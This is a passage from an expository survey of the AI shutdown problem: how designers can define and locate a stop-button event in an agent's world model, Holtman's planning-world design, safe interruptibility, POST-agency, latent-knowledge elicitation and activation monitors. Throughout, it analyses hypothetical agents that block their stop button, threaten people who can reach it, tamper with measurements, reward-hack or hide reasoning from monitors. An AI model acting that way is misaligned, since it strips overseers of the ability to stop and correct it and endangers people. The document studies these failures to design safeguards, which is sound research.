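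People would expect a sensible diamond-maker to decide that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons and keep making diamonds. The article calls this utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. Even a good formula would have to settle unfamiliar cases, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The answer depends on what the diamonds are for, just as whether a closed contact with no flag counts as a press depends on what the button is for.

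According to the article, practical problems will probably arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent may find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. To save memory, an agent might stop tracking the button and keep only one variable, "something stops me within the hour", which covers button presses, power cuts and software crashes. If the agent is made indifferent to that variable, it will also neglect crashes. But its indifference can't be limited to button presses, because its model no longer represents them separately.

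One suggestion is to restrict the agent to models written in a language that designers can search, such as one of objects, categories and causes. The designers could then write a program that searches the model for a structural description of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and run it again each time the model changes. For the button, the program might search for a small part that moves under a person's finger just before a particular wire carries a signal. If it searched only for the cause of the signal, it could find the finger, the contact or a short circuit instead.

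When a search finds several candidates, the article recommends asking the programmers instead of averaging over the matches. This could resolve the three-state example if the agent asks before it jams the contact. But the agent must also know who its programmers are. If its definition of "programmers" refers to things that the new model lacks, it will have the same problem identifying them.

### The designer's concept and the agent's model

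So far the designer's definition has at least started out in a model the designer understood. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from a person's own world model. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Variables that are inferred rather than directly observed are called latent variables. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and to define what "correspond" means.

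Sometimes nothing in the agent's new model corresponds to the old concept. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but a more accurate model will not help them find which part of the world to improve. Trees, by contrast, share a pattern, so examining one helps to predict others, and even an alien with very different concepts could notice this.

A stop button, like a tree, seems relatively easy to find in an agent's world model. But designers may mean that an operator has given an order by pressing the button, and the order may be harder to find. An agent could predict the finger's movement, the contact and the signal by modeling muscles and electricity, without having any variable for an order. If it used the designer's model, it would have that variable but might predict the world less well. Wentworth describes the same dilemma for an AI that tries to serve human values.

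Asking the designer to label examples doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks somebody to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person can judge only what the pictures reveal, so the AI may learn to keep disasters out of the news. Similarly, if designers label pictures of a control panel, the agent may learn to recognise a button that looks pressed. It could then mislabel a button that has jammed halfway or is hidden behind somebody's arm.

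Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares three ways of teaching an agent such a concept. In the first, the agent learns to classify its observations, so a video of the right scene can fool it, and designers cannot label every possible fake in advance.

In the second approach, the agent learns a model of the world separately, and a classifier sorts the states of that model. A video of a finger on a button is then a different state from a real finger on a button. When the model changes, the agent retrains the classifier on the original examples, so the designers don't have to write a new definition. This partly answers the ontology problem.

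Another hypothesis, that "pressed" means "one of the recorded situations that people labelled as pressed", always fits the examples at least as well as the intended one. If engineers label a thousand situations and make two mistakes, the intended concept matches 998 labels and the unwanted one matches all thousand. More negative examples don't help, because every new label fits the unwanted hypothesis by definition. Once the agent is deployed, nobody records and labels its presses for training, so an agent with the unwanted concept treats every real press as an omitted shutdown.

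Retraining also does not resolve the case of the three-state button unless the original examples include a closed contact with no flag. Without such an example, a classifier that counts this state as the event fits the data as well as one that does not.

In Demski's third approach, people also judge the hypotheses. They might classify invented situations, including worlds in which nobody labels anything. A button pressed in such a world still counts as pressed, which rules out the unwanted concept. People could also decide the case of the closed contact with no flag, if the agent presented it to them. The agent would have to explain the states of its learned model in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself.

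### Is a button an easy case?

A button is much easier to specify than human values because it occupies one place, has few positions that matter, and leaves traces that many people and instruments can check. Designers can also change the device to suit the definition, which they cannot do with human happiness. For example, they can replace a springy button with a switch that locks in one of two positions.

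The natural abstraction hypothesis also gives some reason to expect a capable agent to have its own concept of such a device. Wentworth summarises the hypothesis as the claim that most human concepts condense the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts. If a press has predictable effects across a factory, an agent trying to predict what happens in the factory has reason to represent the press.

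*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which one agent's concept must translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each uses a latent variable that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, so that the two are independent once its value is known. This condition is called mediation. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that its value can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas is an example, because measurements in two distant parts of the container give the same temperature, and the detailed motions there are otherwise unrelated.

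Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. Bob's variable must contain any information that appears in both X₁ and X₂, because it explains the whole connection between them. They also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from each of them.

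Suppose the shutdown event is a button press. Let X₁ be an electronic log and X₂ a camera's record of the panel. Each record is wrong about the press 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. The theorem's approximate version limits how uncertain someone who knows Bob's variable can be about the press. When mediation is exact, the limit is twice the uncertainty about the press that remains after reading one record.

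| Chance of a press | Error rate of each record | Uncertainty about the press beforehand | Limit given Bob's variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| 1% | 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.043 bits |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.081 bits | 0.0016 bits |

The guarantee is fairly strong when presses are frequent, but when they are rare, about half the reported presses are false alarms, so the limit is more than half the original uncertainty. More reliable records lower the limit to about 2%. The numbers are invented, but judging from this example, designers can probably make a press easier to translate by recording it accurately in several independent places.

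The theorem helps less when the contact is closed but the flag is unset. The camera then shows a press and the log does not, so redundancy fails in the case the agent has to interpret. Natural latents do not always exist, and when they do, the theorem shows that a translation exists but does not provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables. The 2026 post *A Test Suite for Concepts* says that the literature on natural latents has too few precise examples and connects the mathematics too loosely to the concepts it is meant to describe.

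As evidence that minds converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks appear to represent many human concepts. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses two possible reasons. Training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations remain suitable as a network has to perform more tasks. The paper's transducers resemble de Blanc's finite-state models, and its approximate homomorphisms are maps that roughly preserve the transducers' structure.

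Recent papers disagree about how much neural networks' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a narrower, "Aristotelian" version, in which networks come to agree on which examples are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this agreement still grows with model size after calibration, while growth in centred kernel alignment, a broader measure, largely disappears. They argue that studies reach different conclusions partly because their measures test different kinds of alignment. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the focus on neighbourhoods and argues that networks share relations between examples more than exact distances.

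*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a less favourable result for language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had more similar representations than trained ones, scoring 0.864 versus 0.612 on centred kernel alignment. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models' shared architecture, and the trained models still differed in their reasoning. Two language models could thus represent a button similarly for reasons that don't apply to a human brain. They could also both classify a picture as showing a pressed button but infer different consequences from the press.

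A shutdown definition depends on the agent's predictions of how its actions affect the press and how the press affects everything else. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models that make such predictions as largely unexplored and begins to study it, mainly by comparing nearest neighbours. This comparison is closer to what designers need than one based on still pictures. But two models with a high average score could still disagree about a rare state, such as one where the contact is closed but its flag is not set.

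## Can the event be found in a world model that was learned?

If an agent learns its world model from data, nobody has labelled the part that represents being shut down. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem with Koen Holtman in an online discussion of Holtman's designs. Byrnes pictured the model of a very capable system as a huge network of linked variables, which the system learns from scratch and keeps updating. If one node means "I get turned off" and designers know which one, they can block every inference that passes through it, so that the agent plans as if nobody could turn it off. Alternatively, they could keep the node but prevent the agent from giving it a negative value.

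Byrnes did not know how to find the node reliably. If designers deleted it, the system could reinvent it. Even a system that had never seen a shutdown could work out that one was possible. The system might also represent shutdown in four unconnected ways, and designers would have to find all four.

When Byrnes asked whether programmers would write the world model by hand, Holtman answered that they would write only certain key parts. They specify the large-scale structure, including variables such as the state of the environment and the agent's action, and the arrows between them. The learning system supplies a function that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and any finer network it learns stays inside that function. Designers don't have to search the learned part for the off switch, because they arrange the hand-written part so that, in the model, pressing the switch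 has no effect on the agent's ability to act.

### Checking the button outside the planning world

Holtman specifies this agent in the same paper as the input terminal. At each step, the agent records the state it was in, the action it took and the state that followed. A learning system uses these records to produce a prediction function L, which should approximate S, the rule by which the real environment changes. The agent builds a planning world from L, the current state and a reward function, and works out the best policy in that world.

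Before the agent acts, its program checks whether its operating mode is "go" or "stop". In go mode, the agent takes the action that is best in the planning world. In stop mode, it does nothing at that step or any later one, although a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown policy.

The mode changes to "stop" if stop_pressed(s) is true, meaning somebody has pressed the button in the current state s. It also changes after a fixed running time, in case the overseers can no longer act. The third trigger is the agent's expected reward in the planning world exceeding a limit. Holtman treats that expected reward as a measure of the agent's power, and the limit is a precaution against a sudden rise in the agent's intelligence.

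None of these checks exists in the planning world. L may correctly predict that somebody will press the button, making stop_pressed true in the predicted state, but the agent in the planning world keeps working. If it expects a reward of 100, it expects the same reward whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore won't give up any reward to prevent a press, and the design needs no compensation term.

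One objection is that an intelligent agent would notice that the checks limit its reward and remove them. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and nothing there stops it. The real agent carries out a policy. For anyone who still wants to call the real agent a reward maximiser, Holtman offers a reward function that gives it one point whenever it follows its policy, including when that means stopping.

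Byrnes also asked how this differs from building an off switch and not telling the agent about it. Holtman answered that a reasonably curious agent would eventually discover a secret switch, and safety would then depend on whether the agent began to care about it. Holtman's agent can know about its button from the start.

The agent has no direct incentive to control the button if L equals S, but an error in L can create one. In Holtman's example, L wrongly predicts that a press will set off explosives and destroy the agent's paperclip factory, so the agent tries to prevent presses. Holtman concludes that the agent should start work with a prediction function that is quite accurate.

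L might also contain a copy of the agent's own computer, including the code that stops it. If L predicts that this copy controls the machinery and the chosen action has no effect, every action leads to the same predicted future, and Holtman expects the agent to freeze. The agent is more dangerous if L mixes the two, for example by predicting that the machinery follows the chosen action half the time and the copy the other half. The copy stops after a press, so the agent expects a press to lose it half of its 100 points. If it thinks a press is 10% likely, it will give up as much as 0.1 × 50 = 5 points to prevent it. Holtman considers such errors very unlikely in a high-quality learning system.

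Stop buttons commonly cut power to the motors, which would cause the same trouble even if L were accurate. Holtman counts the agent's sensors and motors as part of its environment, so L covers them. Suppose the button changes the operating mode and also cuts the motors' power. L will then correctly predict that the agent's commands move nothing after a press. In its planning world, the agent now loses all 100 points if the button is pressed, and it will give up as many as 10 to prevent a press. The loss of motor power is an omitted shutdown, even though the same button causes it. Designers could make the button act only on the operating mode, but it would then no longer stop an agent whose computer had failed. Otherwise, they would have to find the prediction about the motors inside L and change it.

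### Matching predicted and real sensor readings

The function stop_pressed(s) takes a complete state of the environment as input. In the basic design, the agent observes this state in full, and the states in its planning world have the same format. That assumption avoids the pointers problem, but Holtman calls it unrealistic for agents with limited sensors. Such an agent has to estimate the state, and its designers will probably choose a compact format that looks quite unlike the world.

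Holtman therefore gives a criterion for symbol grounding that needs only sensor readings. One function, sr, extracts the readings from a state of the real environment. Designers write a second function, srp, which extracts predicted readings from a state in the planning world. For every state s and every action a, the following must hold with probability 1:

sr(real state now) ≈ srp(modeled state now), and

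sr(real state after a) ≈ srp(modeled state after a).

If the button sends its own reading to the agent, the criterion requires L to predict that reading correctly, but not to have a separate part for the button. Holtman notes that, apart from the readings, the planning world may be almost a black box. The usual criteria in reinforcement learning require even less, because they ground only the actions and the reward signal. A model could satisfy them with no recognisable representation of the button, or with the four that Byrnes describes.

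Holtman also considers a learned model that people can read, a long list of physical objects with their positions and movements. Designers could find the button in the list and edit its surroundings before the agent plans. But misleading sensor readings might still cause the learning system to record the wrong positions for objects.

Checking every action matters because a model can fit all past data while ignoring what the agent does. In the record, the agent's actions followed from its program, so a model could predict the next state by simulating the agent's computer and using the result to predict what the motors do. A model could also be a table that lists the next state for every state in the record. Either model would be useless for choosing an action because it predicts the same future for every action.

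Holtman relies on exploration and simplicity to rule out these models. If the agent acts at random 1% of the time, the record will include actions its usual policy would not have chosen, and a model that ignores actions will often get their results wrong. A learning system can also prefer the more compact of two models that fit the record equally well, which counts against the giant table. With enough data and both of these methods, the learned model usually connects the actions properly. But a random action might damage the mechanism that stops the agent.

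The record is least informative about what happens after someone presses the button. Holtman's agent does nothing in stop mode, and letting it act at random then would defeat the purpose of the button. So the record contains no cases of the agent acting after a press, except perhaps in the step before the mode changes.

Suppose the button affects only the operating mode, and compare a model in which the machinery always follows the agent's commands with one in which a press disables the machinery. Both correctly predict that the factory stands still after every press in the record. The first model is simpler because it needs no special rule for the button, but a manual that describes ordinary emergency stops would support the second. If the agent gives the second model probability w, it expects to lose 100w from a press. With a 10% chance of a press, it will give up 1 to block the button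 once w exceeds 0.1.

Designers can supply the missing cases before the agent starts work, because Holtman allows the initial record to include observations from a simulator. In the simulator, they can disable stop mode, press the button and let the agent keep acting.

### Threatening people who can reach the button

Even with an accurate model, the agent may have reasons other than avoiding shutdown to control the button. In Holtman's example, a paperclip-making agent considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. The people in its planning world behave like real people, and threats work better on people who cannot reach a stop button, so the agent has an indirect incentive to block the button first.

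In an invented example, ordinary work is worth 100 to the agent, a successful threat is worth 200 and a failed one 50. If people can reach the button, the threat succeeds 20% of the time, so it is worth 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 50 = 80 and the agent prefers ordinary work. If they cannot, the threat succeeds 60% of the time and is worth 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. Blocking the button subtracts 5, which leaves 135, so the agent blocks it and makes the threat, even though it would lose nothing from a press in its planning world.

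Holtman advises overseers to watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If the agent predicts that they will always press it in time, it has no reason to try. The limit on expected reward may also help. If designers have set it at 120, the real agent stops before its first step if its plan is worth 135. A plan worth 115 would stay under the limit and still be better than ordinary work. The agent's choice depends on how L predicts that frightened people will behave, and that prediction is in the learned part of the model.

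### Learning from a few shutdowns

Shutdowns are usually rare, so an agent has little data from which to learn about them. Suppose nobody has pressed the button in 10,000 hours. If the probability of a press were 0.03% each hour, such a record would still occur about 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one press in a 720-hour month would be 19%. The agent cannot confidently rule out this rate from its own experience, and a model that predicts nobody will ever press the button fits the record even better.

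Many shutdowns also stop the agent from collecting data. Holtman's agent can keep observing in stop mode, but an agent whose computer loses power records nothing until somebody restarts it. Its data may show a hand near the button and then a jump in the clock. A power cut or a software crash leaves a similar gap, so unless another device records the cause, the agent may learn a single concept of interruption that covers all three. After a permanent shutdown the agent learns nothing, so its idea of what follows has to come from other agents' records, a simulator or general knowledge.

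The few presses an agent observes usually come with other cues. Operators may press the button only after a red warning light comes on, or at the end of a shift. If the light preceded all twenty presses in the record, a model that treats the light as the cause of shutdown fits the record as well as one that treats the button as the cause. If designers then mistake the model's representation of the light for the button and make the agent indifferent to it, the agent will neglect warning lights, and the specification of shutdown will omit any press that happens without the light.

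Drills at random times would provide more examples and break the correlation between the button and the light, much as exploration breaks the correlation between actions and the states in which the agent usually takes them. But a drill normally ends with a restart, so an agent that has experienced only drills may expect every shutdown to be brief. It might also notice that presses outside drills tend to follow bad work. Designers would need examples of several kinds of press, including some that lead to a long or permanent stop, and would probably have to simulate those.

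### Inferring the model from the agent's choices

Designers who can't identify the event inside a learned model might infer the model from the agent's behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment, however the agent was built or trained.

The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. P is the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent receives goals made up of subgoals, such as reaching one state immediately and another eventually. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in sequence. If δ is the agent's maximum failure rate, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

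Some goals let an agent choose between alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a long series of steps or find an engineer. If a competent robot looks for an engineer, that suggests its own repair would be less likely to succeed than the search. An algorithm can vary the alternatives and use the robot's choices to estimate these probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses a simple form of this test. Suppose an outcome has probability p at each attempt. The agent can achieve its goal either by making the outcome happen r times or by making it fail to happen s times, and its first action shows which it is attempting. An optimal agent tries for the outcome only if

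pʳ ≥ (1 − p)ˢ.

A tester can set r to 1 and increase s until the agent changes its choice. If p is 10%, the agent changes when s reaches 22, because 22 failures in a row are slightly less likely than one success. If p is 0.1%, it doesn't change until s is about 6,900. If the tester stops at s = 100 and the agent hasn't changed, the tester learns only that p is below about 3.3%, and can't distinguish an outcome that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that never happens.

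The general error bound has a similar consequence. Richens and colleagues show that the model they extract, P̂, satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table applies this to an agent with a failure rate of 10%.

| True probability P | Largest error at a goal depth of 101 | Depth that limits the error to a tenth of P |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 percentage points | About 220 |
| 10% | 4.5 percentage points | About 2,000 |
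| 0.1% | 0.47 percentage points | About 220,000 |

If an agent's stop button has a 0.1% chance of being pressed at each step, the model extracted at a depth of 101 could put that chance at zero or at more than five times its true value. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, need not learn every rare transition. An agent could therefore do long tasks well and still have a poor model of its stop button. The bound gives the largest possible error, so a particular agent's model may be more accurate than the bound guarantees.

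*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* later gave a tighter error bound for some agents, which shrinks in proportion to log n/n instead of 1/√n. It holds for optimal agents and, with goals about three times as deep, for agents with a failure rate below one half. When n is 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the newer bound is about 0.0009 and the earlier one is about 0.01.

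*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines particular transitions, which suits a designer who mainly wants to know about the button. Its experiments used ten agents built from limited samples of random walks through an environment. The error in the models recovered from these agents fell as the agents handled deeper goals, and the method certified an error of at most 0.67%. That is accurate enough for a common transition, but for a press with a probability of 0.1%, that bound would still be more than six times the probability.

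Permanent shutdown also breaks the theorem's assumption that the agent can get from every state to every other, because no action leads out of it. A stop followed by a restart could satisfy this assumption. The theorem also excludes agents that care only about immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even the optimal choices of such an agent reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities, because they show which action is best but not how likely it is to work.

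The method also needs a list of states before it starts. A tester has to specify a goal such as "keep the machine running after somebody presses the button", so the tester must already be able to recognise a press. The results show how the agent acts towards that state, but not which of its internal concepts represents the state, or whether four of them do.

The choices of an agent with a separate planning world reveal what it plans for, but may not reveal what it expects to happen. They could still be useful to Holtman, because a tester could offer the agent a choice between a route that passes near its stop button and a slightly longer route that avoids it. If a press does nothing in the planning world, the agent should take the shorter route. If it takes the longer one, L may contain one of the errors described above. The extraction theorem would not guarantee that this test works, because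 the real agent stops after a press and so fails many goals that an agent without a stop button could achieve.

### Reading a network's activations

An agent may represent a press without revealing it in its behaviour. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the image stays the same, but the AI's internal state may still represent the theft.

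The 2021 report considered training a "reporter" to read this internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can provide correct answers for training only when they know what happened. A reporter that translates the AI's knowledge honestly will match those answers, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ when tampering has fooled the person, and people can't label those cases correctly. A reporter for a stop button could likewise learn to answer "Would the operators think the button works?" when asked "Does the button work?" The report found counterexamples to its proposed training methods and left the problem open.

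In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark of four text datasets for a narrower version of this problem, which they called measurement tampering detection. Each example contains a text and several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A language model has learned to predict the measurements, and researchers have reliable labels for the easier cases. The task is to distinguish real successes from tampering among examples in which every measurement is positive. Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the best possible performance.

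For a stop button, the measurements might come from the electrical contact, a camera and a log. If an agent has altered all three, comparing their readings will not help, but the agent's internal state may differ from what it would be if the button had not been pressed.

Researchers often look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal efficiently while a model runs. This suggests some safety-relevant concepts are easy to read from activations, at least where researchers can collect examples of them.

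A probe for button presses would need labelled examples of presses, and because presses are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most of its detections false. Suppose a probe detects 99% of presses and wrongly fires in 1% of other cases. If somebody presses the button in one case out of a thousand, about ten in eleven detections will be false. Designers could still use the detections as warnings, but if they attach a compensation term to the probe's output, that output becomes the modeled event, and in most of the cases it covers, nobody has pressed the button.

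Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, test whether using a network's individual neurons removes the need for labels. They choose each neuron based on what activates it and what it adds to the output. In open-weight language models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing a model's activations along these neurons' output directions steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

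Shone and Dunlap's work also bears on Byrnes's worry that a system could reinvent a deleted node. They examined methods meant to make a model unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it from the network. If a similar method removed an agent's ability to answer questions about its off switch, designers could not conclude that the agent had stopped using what it knows about the switch in its plans.

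### Translating activations into text

A newer method describes activations in ordinary language, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which concept to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to write an explanation of an activation from the original model and the other to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. The first copy gets more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

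Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, explains that the method needs the second copy because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Researchers can't check an explanation directly, so they check how accurately the second copy reconstructs the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The score is about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on text summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 with the full method.

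An explanation can score highly even if it omits a rare concept. Suppose information about a stop button accounts for 0.1% of the variance in a model's activations. Leaving it out of every explanation would lower the score by at most 0.001.

The explanations helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages.

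They also found that explanations could contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations of several neighbouring words. But the details matter for shutdown. An explanation that mentions "being switched off" could be right about the theme but wrong about whether the event was a press or a received signal, or whether it was a request to stop or a power failure.

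To test whether an explanation describes something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one from a case where Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the resulting verses were odd.

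A similar experiment could test a suspected representation of a stop button. Researchers could change the agent's belief from "somebody has pressed the button" to "nobody has pressed the button" and see whether its plan changes as expected. If it does, they have found something that influences the plan. If it doesn't, they may have edited the wrong layer or only one of several representations. Editing a belief differs from planning under do(button unpressed), because the edit might also change the agent's beliefs about the operators or the wire.

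Researchers also can't compare an explanation with what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for signs that Claude suspected a test without saying so. They compared test transcripts with real use and rewrote some tests to make them more realistic. The explanations mentioned testing more often for the tests than for real use, and less often after the rewriting. Designers could make similar comparisons between working buttons, disconnected buttons and buttons that only look pressed. This would show whether the explanations reflect those differences, but not whether they reflect differences the designers didn't think to create.

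Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved much of its effort to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. The team had previously aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

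One reason for the change at Anthropic is that models' written reasoning may reveal less about what they are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Such an agent might take a possible shutdown into account without mentioning it. Lindsey argues that the loss of readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

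A monitor can be useful even if it misses some representations of shutdown, because it may catch the agent through another, but indifference requires finding all of them. Suppose an agent has Byrnes's four representations and researchers independently have a 90% chance of finding each one. They will find at least one 99.99% of the time, but all four only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. If they miss one and the agent can still use it to predict what it would lose, the agent may have as much reason to block the button as before.

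## Can an agent be made safe to stop without representing the event?

Designers who can't find every representation of shutdown inside an agent may prefer a design that doesn't depend on finding any. Several proposals leave the shutdown button out of the agent's learning or its goals. Each still requires designers to define something closely related, such as when to override the agent, when its run has ended, or what state it should stop in.

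### Overriding the agent's actions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a bigger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors. Nobody intended this, but the robot learns from the person's intervention as though the rain and being carried in were part of the task.

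They propose taking over the robot's actions instead of changing its surroundings. Designers supply a function that determines, from the history so far, whether to interrupt, and an interruption policy that then chooses the actions, for example by making the robot step back from a cliff. The learning algorithm treats the step back as the robot's own decision. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

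Whether an agent can be made safe to stop without representing the event depends on its algorithm. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, an agent in state 1 can take action a, which earns 1 and leads to state 2, or action b, which earns 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action a earns 1 and action b earns nothing. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take b at least half the time. A reward's value halves with each step of delay.

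Without interruptions, always taking action a is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and always staying in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With interruptions, entering state 2 is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that accounts for the interruptions avoids that state.

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each state. After every step, they move an estimate towards a target, which here is the reward just received plus half the estimated value of the next action. They differ in which next action they use.

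| Algorithm | Next action used in the target | Value of a in state 1 | Value of b in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | 2 | 1.9 |
| Sarsa | The one the agent really takes, forced or not | Below 1.75 | 1.8 |
| Safe-Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | 2 | 1.9 |

When an interruption forces b in state 2, Sarsa uses that b in its target, which lowers its estimate for entering state 2. Q-learning uses the better action, a, so the interruption doesn't affect that estimate. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa fixes Sarsa by drawing the target's action from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced one. It can do this at every step, so it needs no information about which actions were forced.

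The agent therefore needs no concept of interruption, but designers must specify when interruptions start and what the agent does during them. The protection covers only stops that replace the agent's actions. If a person picks the robot up or its motors lose power, a Q-learning agent learns from the result as it would from any other event. To keep the warehouse robot from learning to stay indoors because of rain, the interruption policy would have to drive it inside.

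Interruptions also have to fail sometimes while the agent is learning, because otherwise they might keep it from exploring. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, an interruption after t steps fails with probability 1/log t, which is about 7% after a million steps. Designers can scale this probability down by a constant factor. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, which excludes a permanent stop.

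Other algorithms are less well understood. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests agents in an environment where stepping on a button disables the interruption. It lists policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly according to the rewards its actions earn, alongside Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods are easy to fix. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that when several agents learn together, overriding their actions may change the joint policy they learn. A warehouse robot, for example, would treat another robot's forced stop as an ordinary event in its environment.

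One objection is that this approach works only while the agent can't represent being interrupted. A Q-learner's table of estimates doesn't represent overrides. But an agent that plans with a world model might notice that it takes the same unexpected action whenever someone picks up the remote control. If it predicted that it would take b half the time in state 2, it would compare the same figures as Sarsa and stay in state 1.

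Orseau and Armstrong partly answer this question by proving a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised planner that considers every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. But all these environments take the agent's action as an input, so none contains the override mechanism that replaces that action. A real agent's computer is part of the world, and an accurate world model could include both the computer and the override mechanism.

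Sometimes an agent should anticipate being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that someone interrupts for an hour at 2am every night, and which should leave its tasks in good order beforehand. They think this may require a completely different solution. An agent can't prepare for a stop that its plans don't include, so its designers would again need it to represent the event.

### Counting steps instead of presses

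*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) replaces the button with trajectory length. A trajectory is a possible sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Preference is defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

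Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. In one example, people want to shut down an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting would use up one paperclip but make a second step much more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it stops after one step | 1 | 0 |
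| Paperclips if it stops after two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of a second step | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately at each length and allows shutdown because that is better at both lengths. It doesn't choose at random in this case, because both lengths are possible under each option.

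It makes no difference what ends the run. In the earlier example of the power cut, buying a battery would only lower this agent's score at each run length, so the agent wouldn't buy one. Using run length therefore covers shutdowns that a definition based on the button omits, as long as somebody has specified when a run ends.

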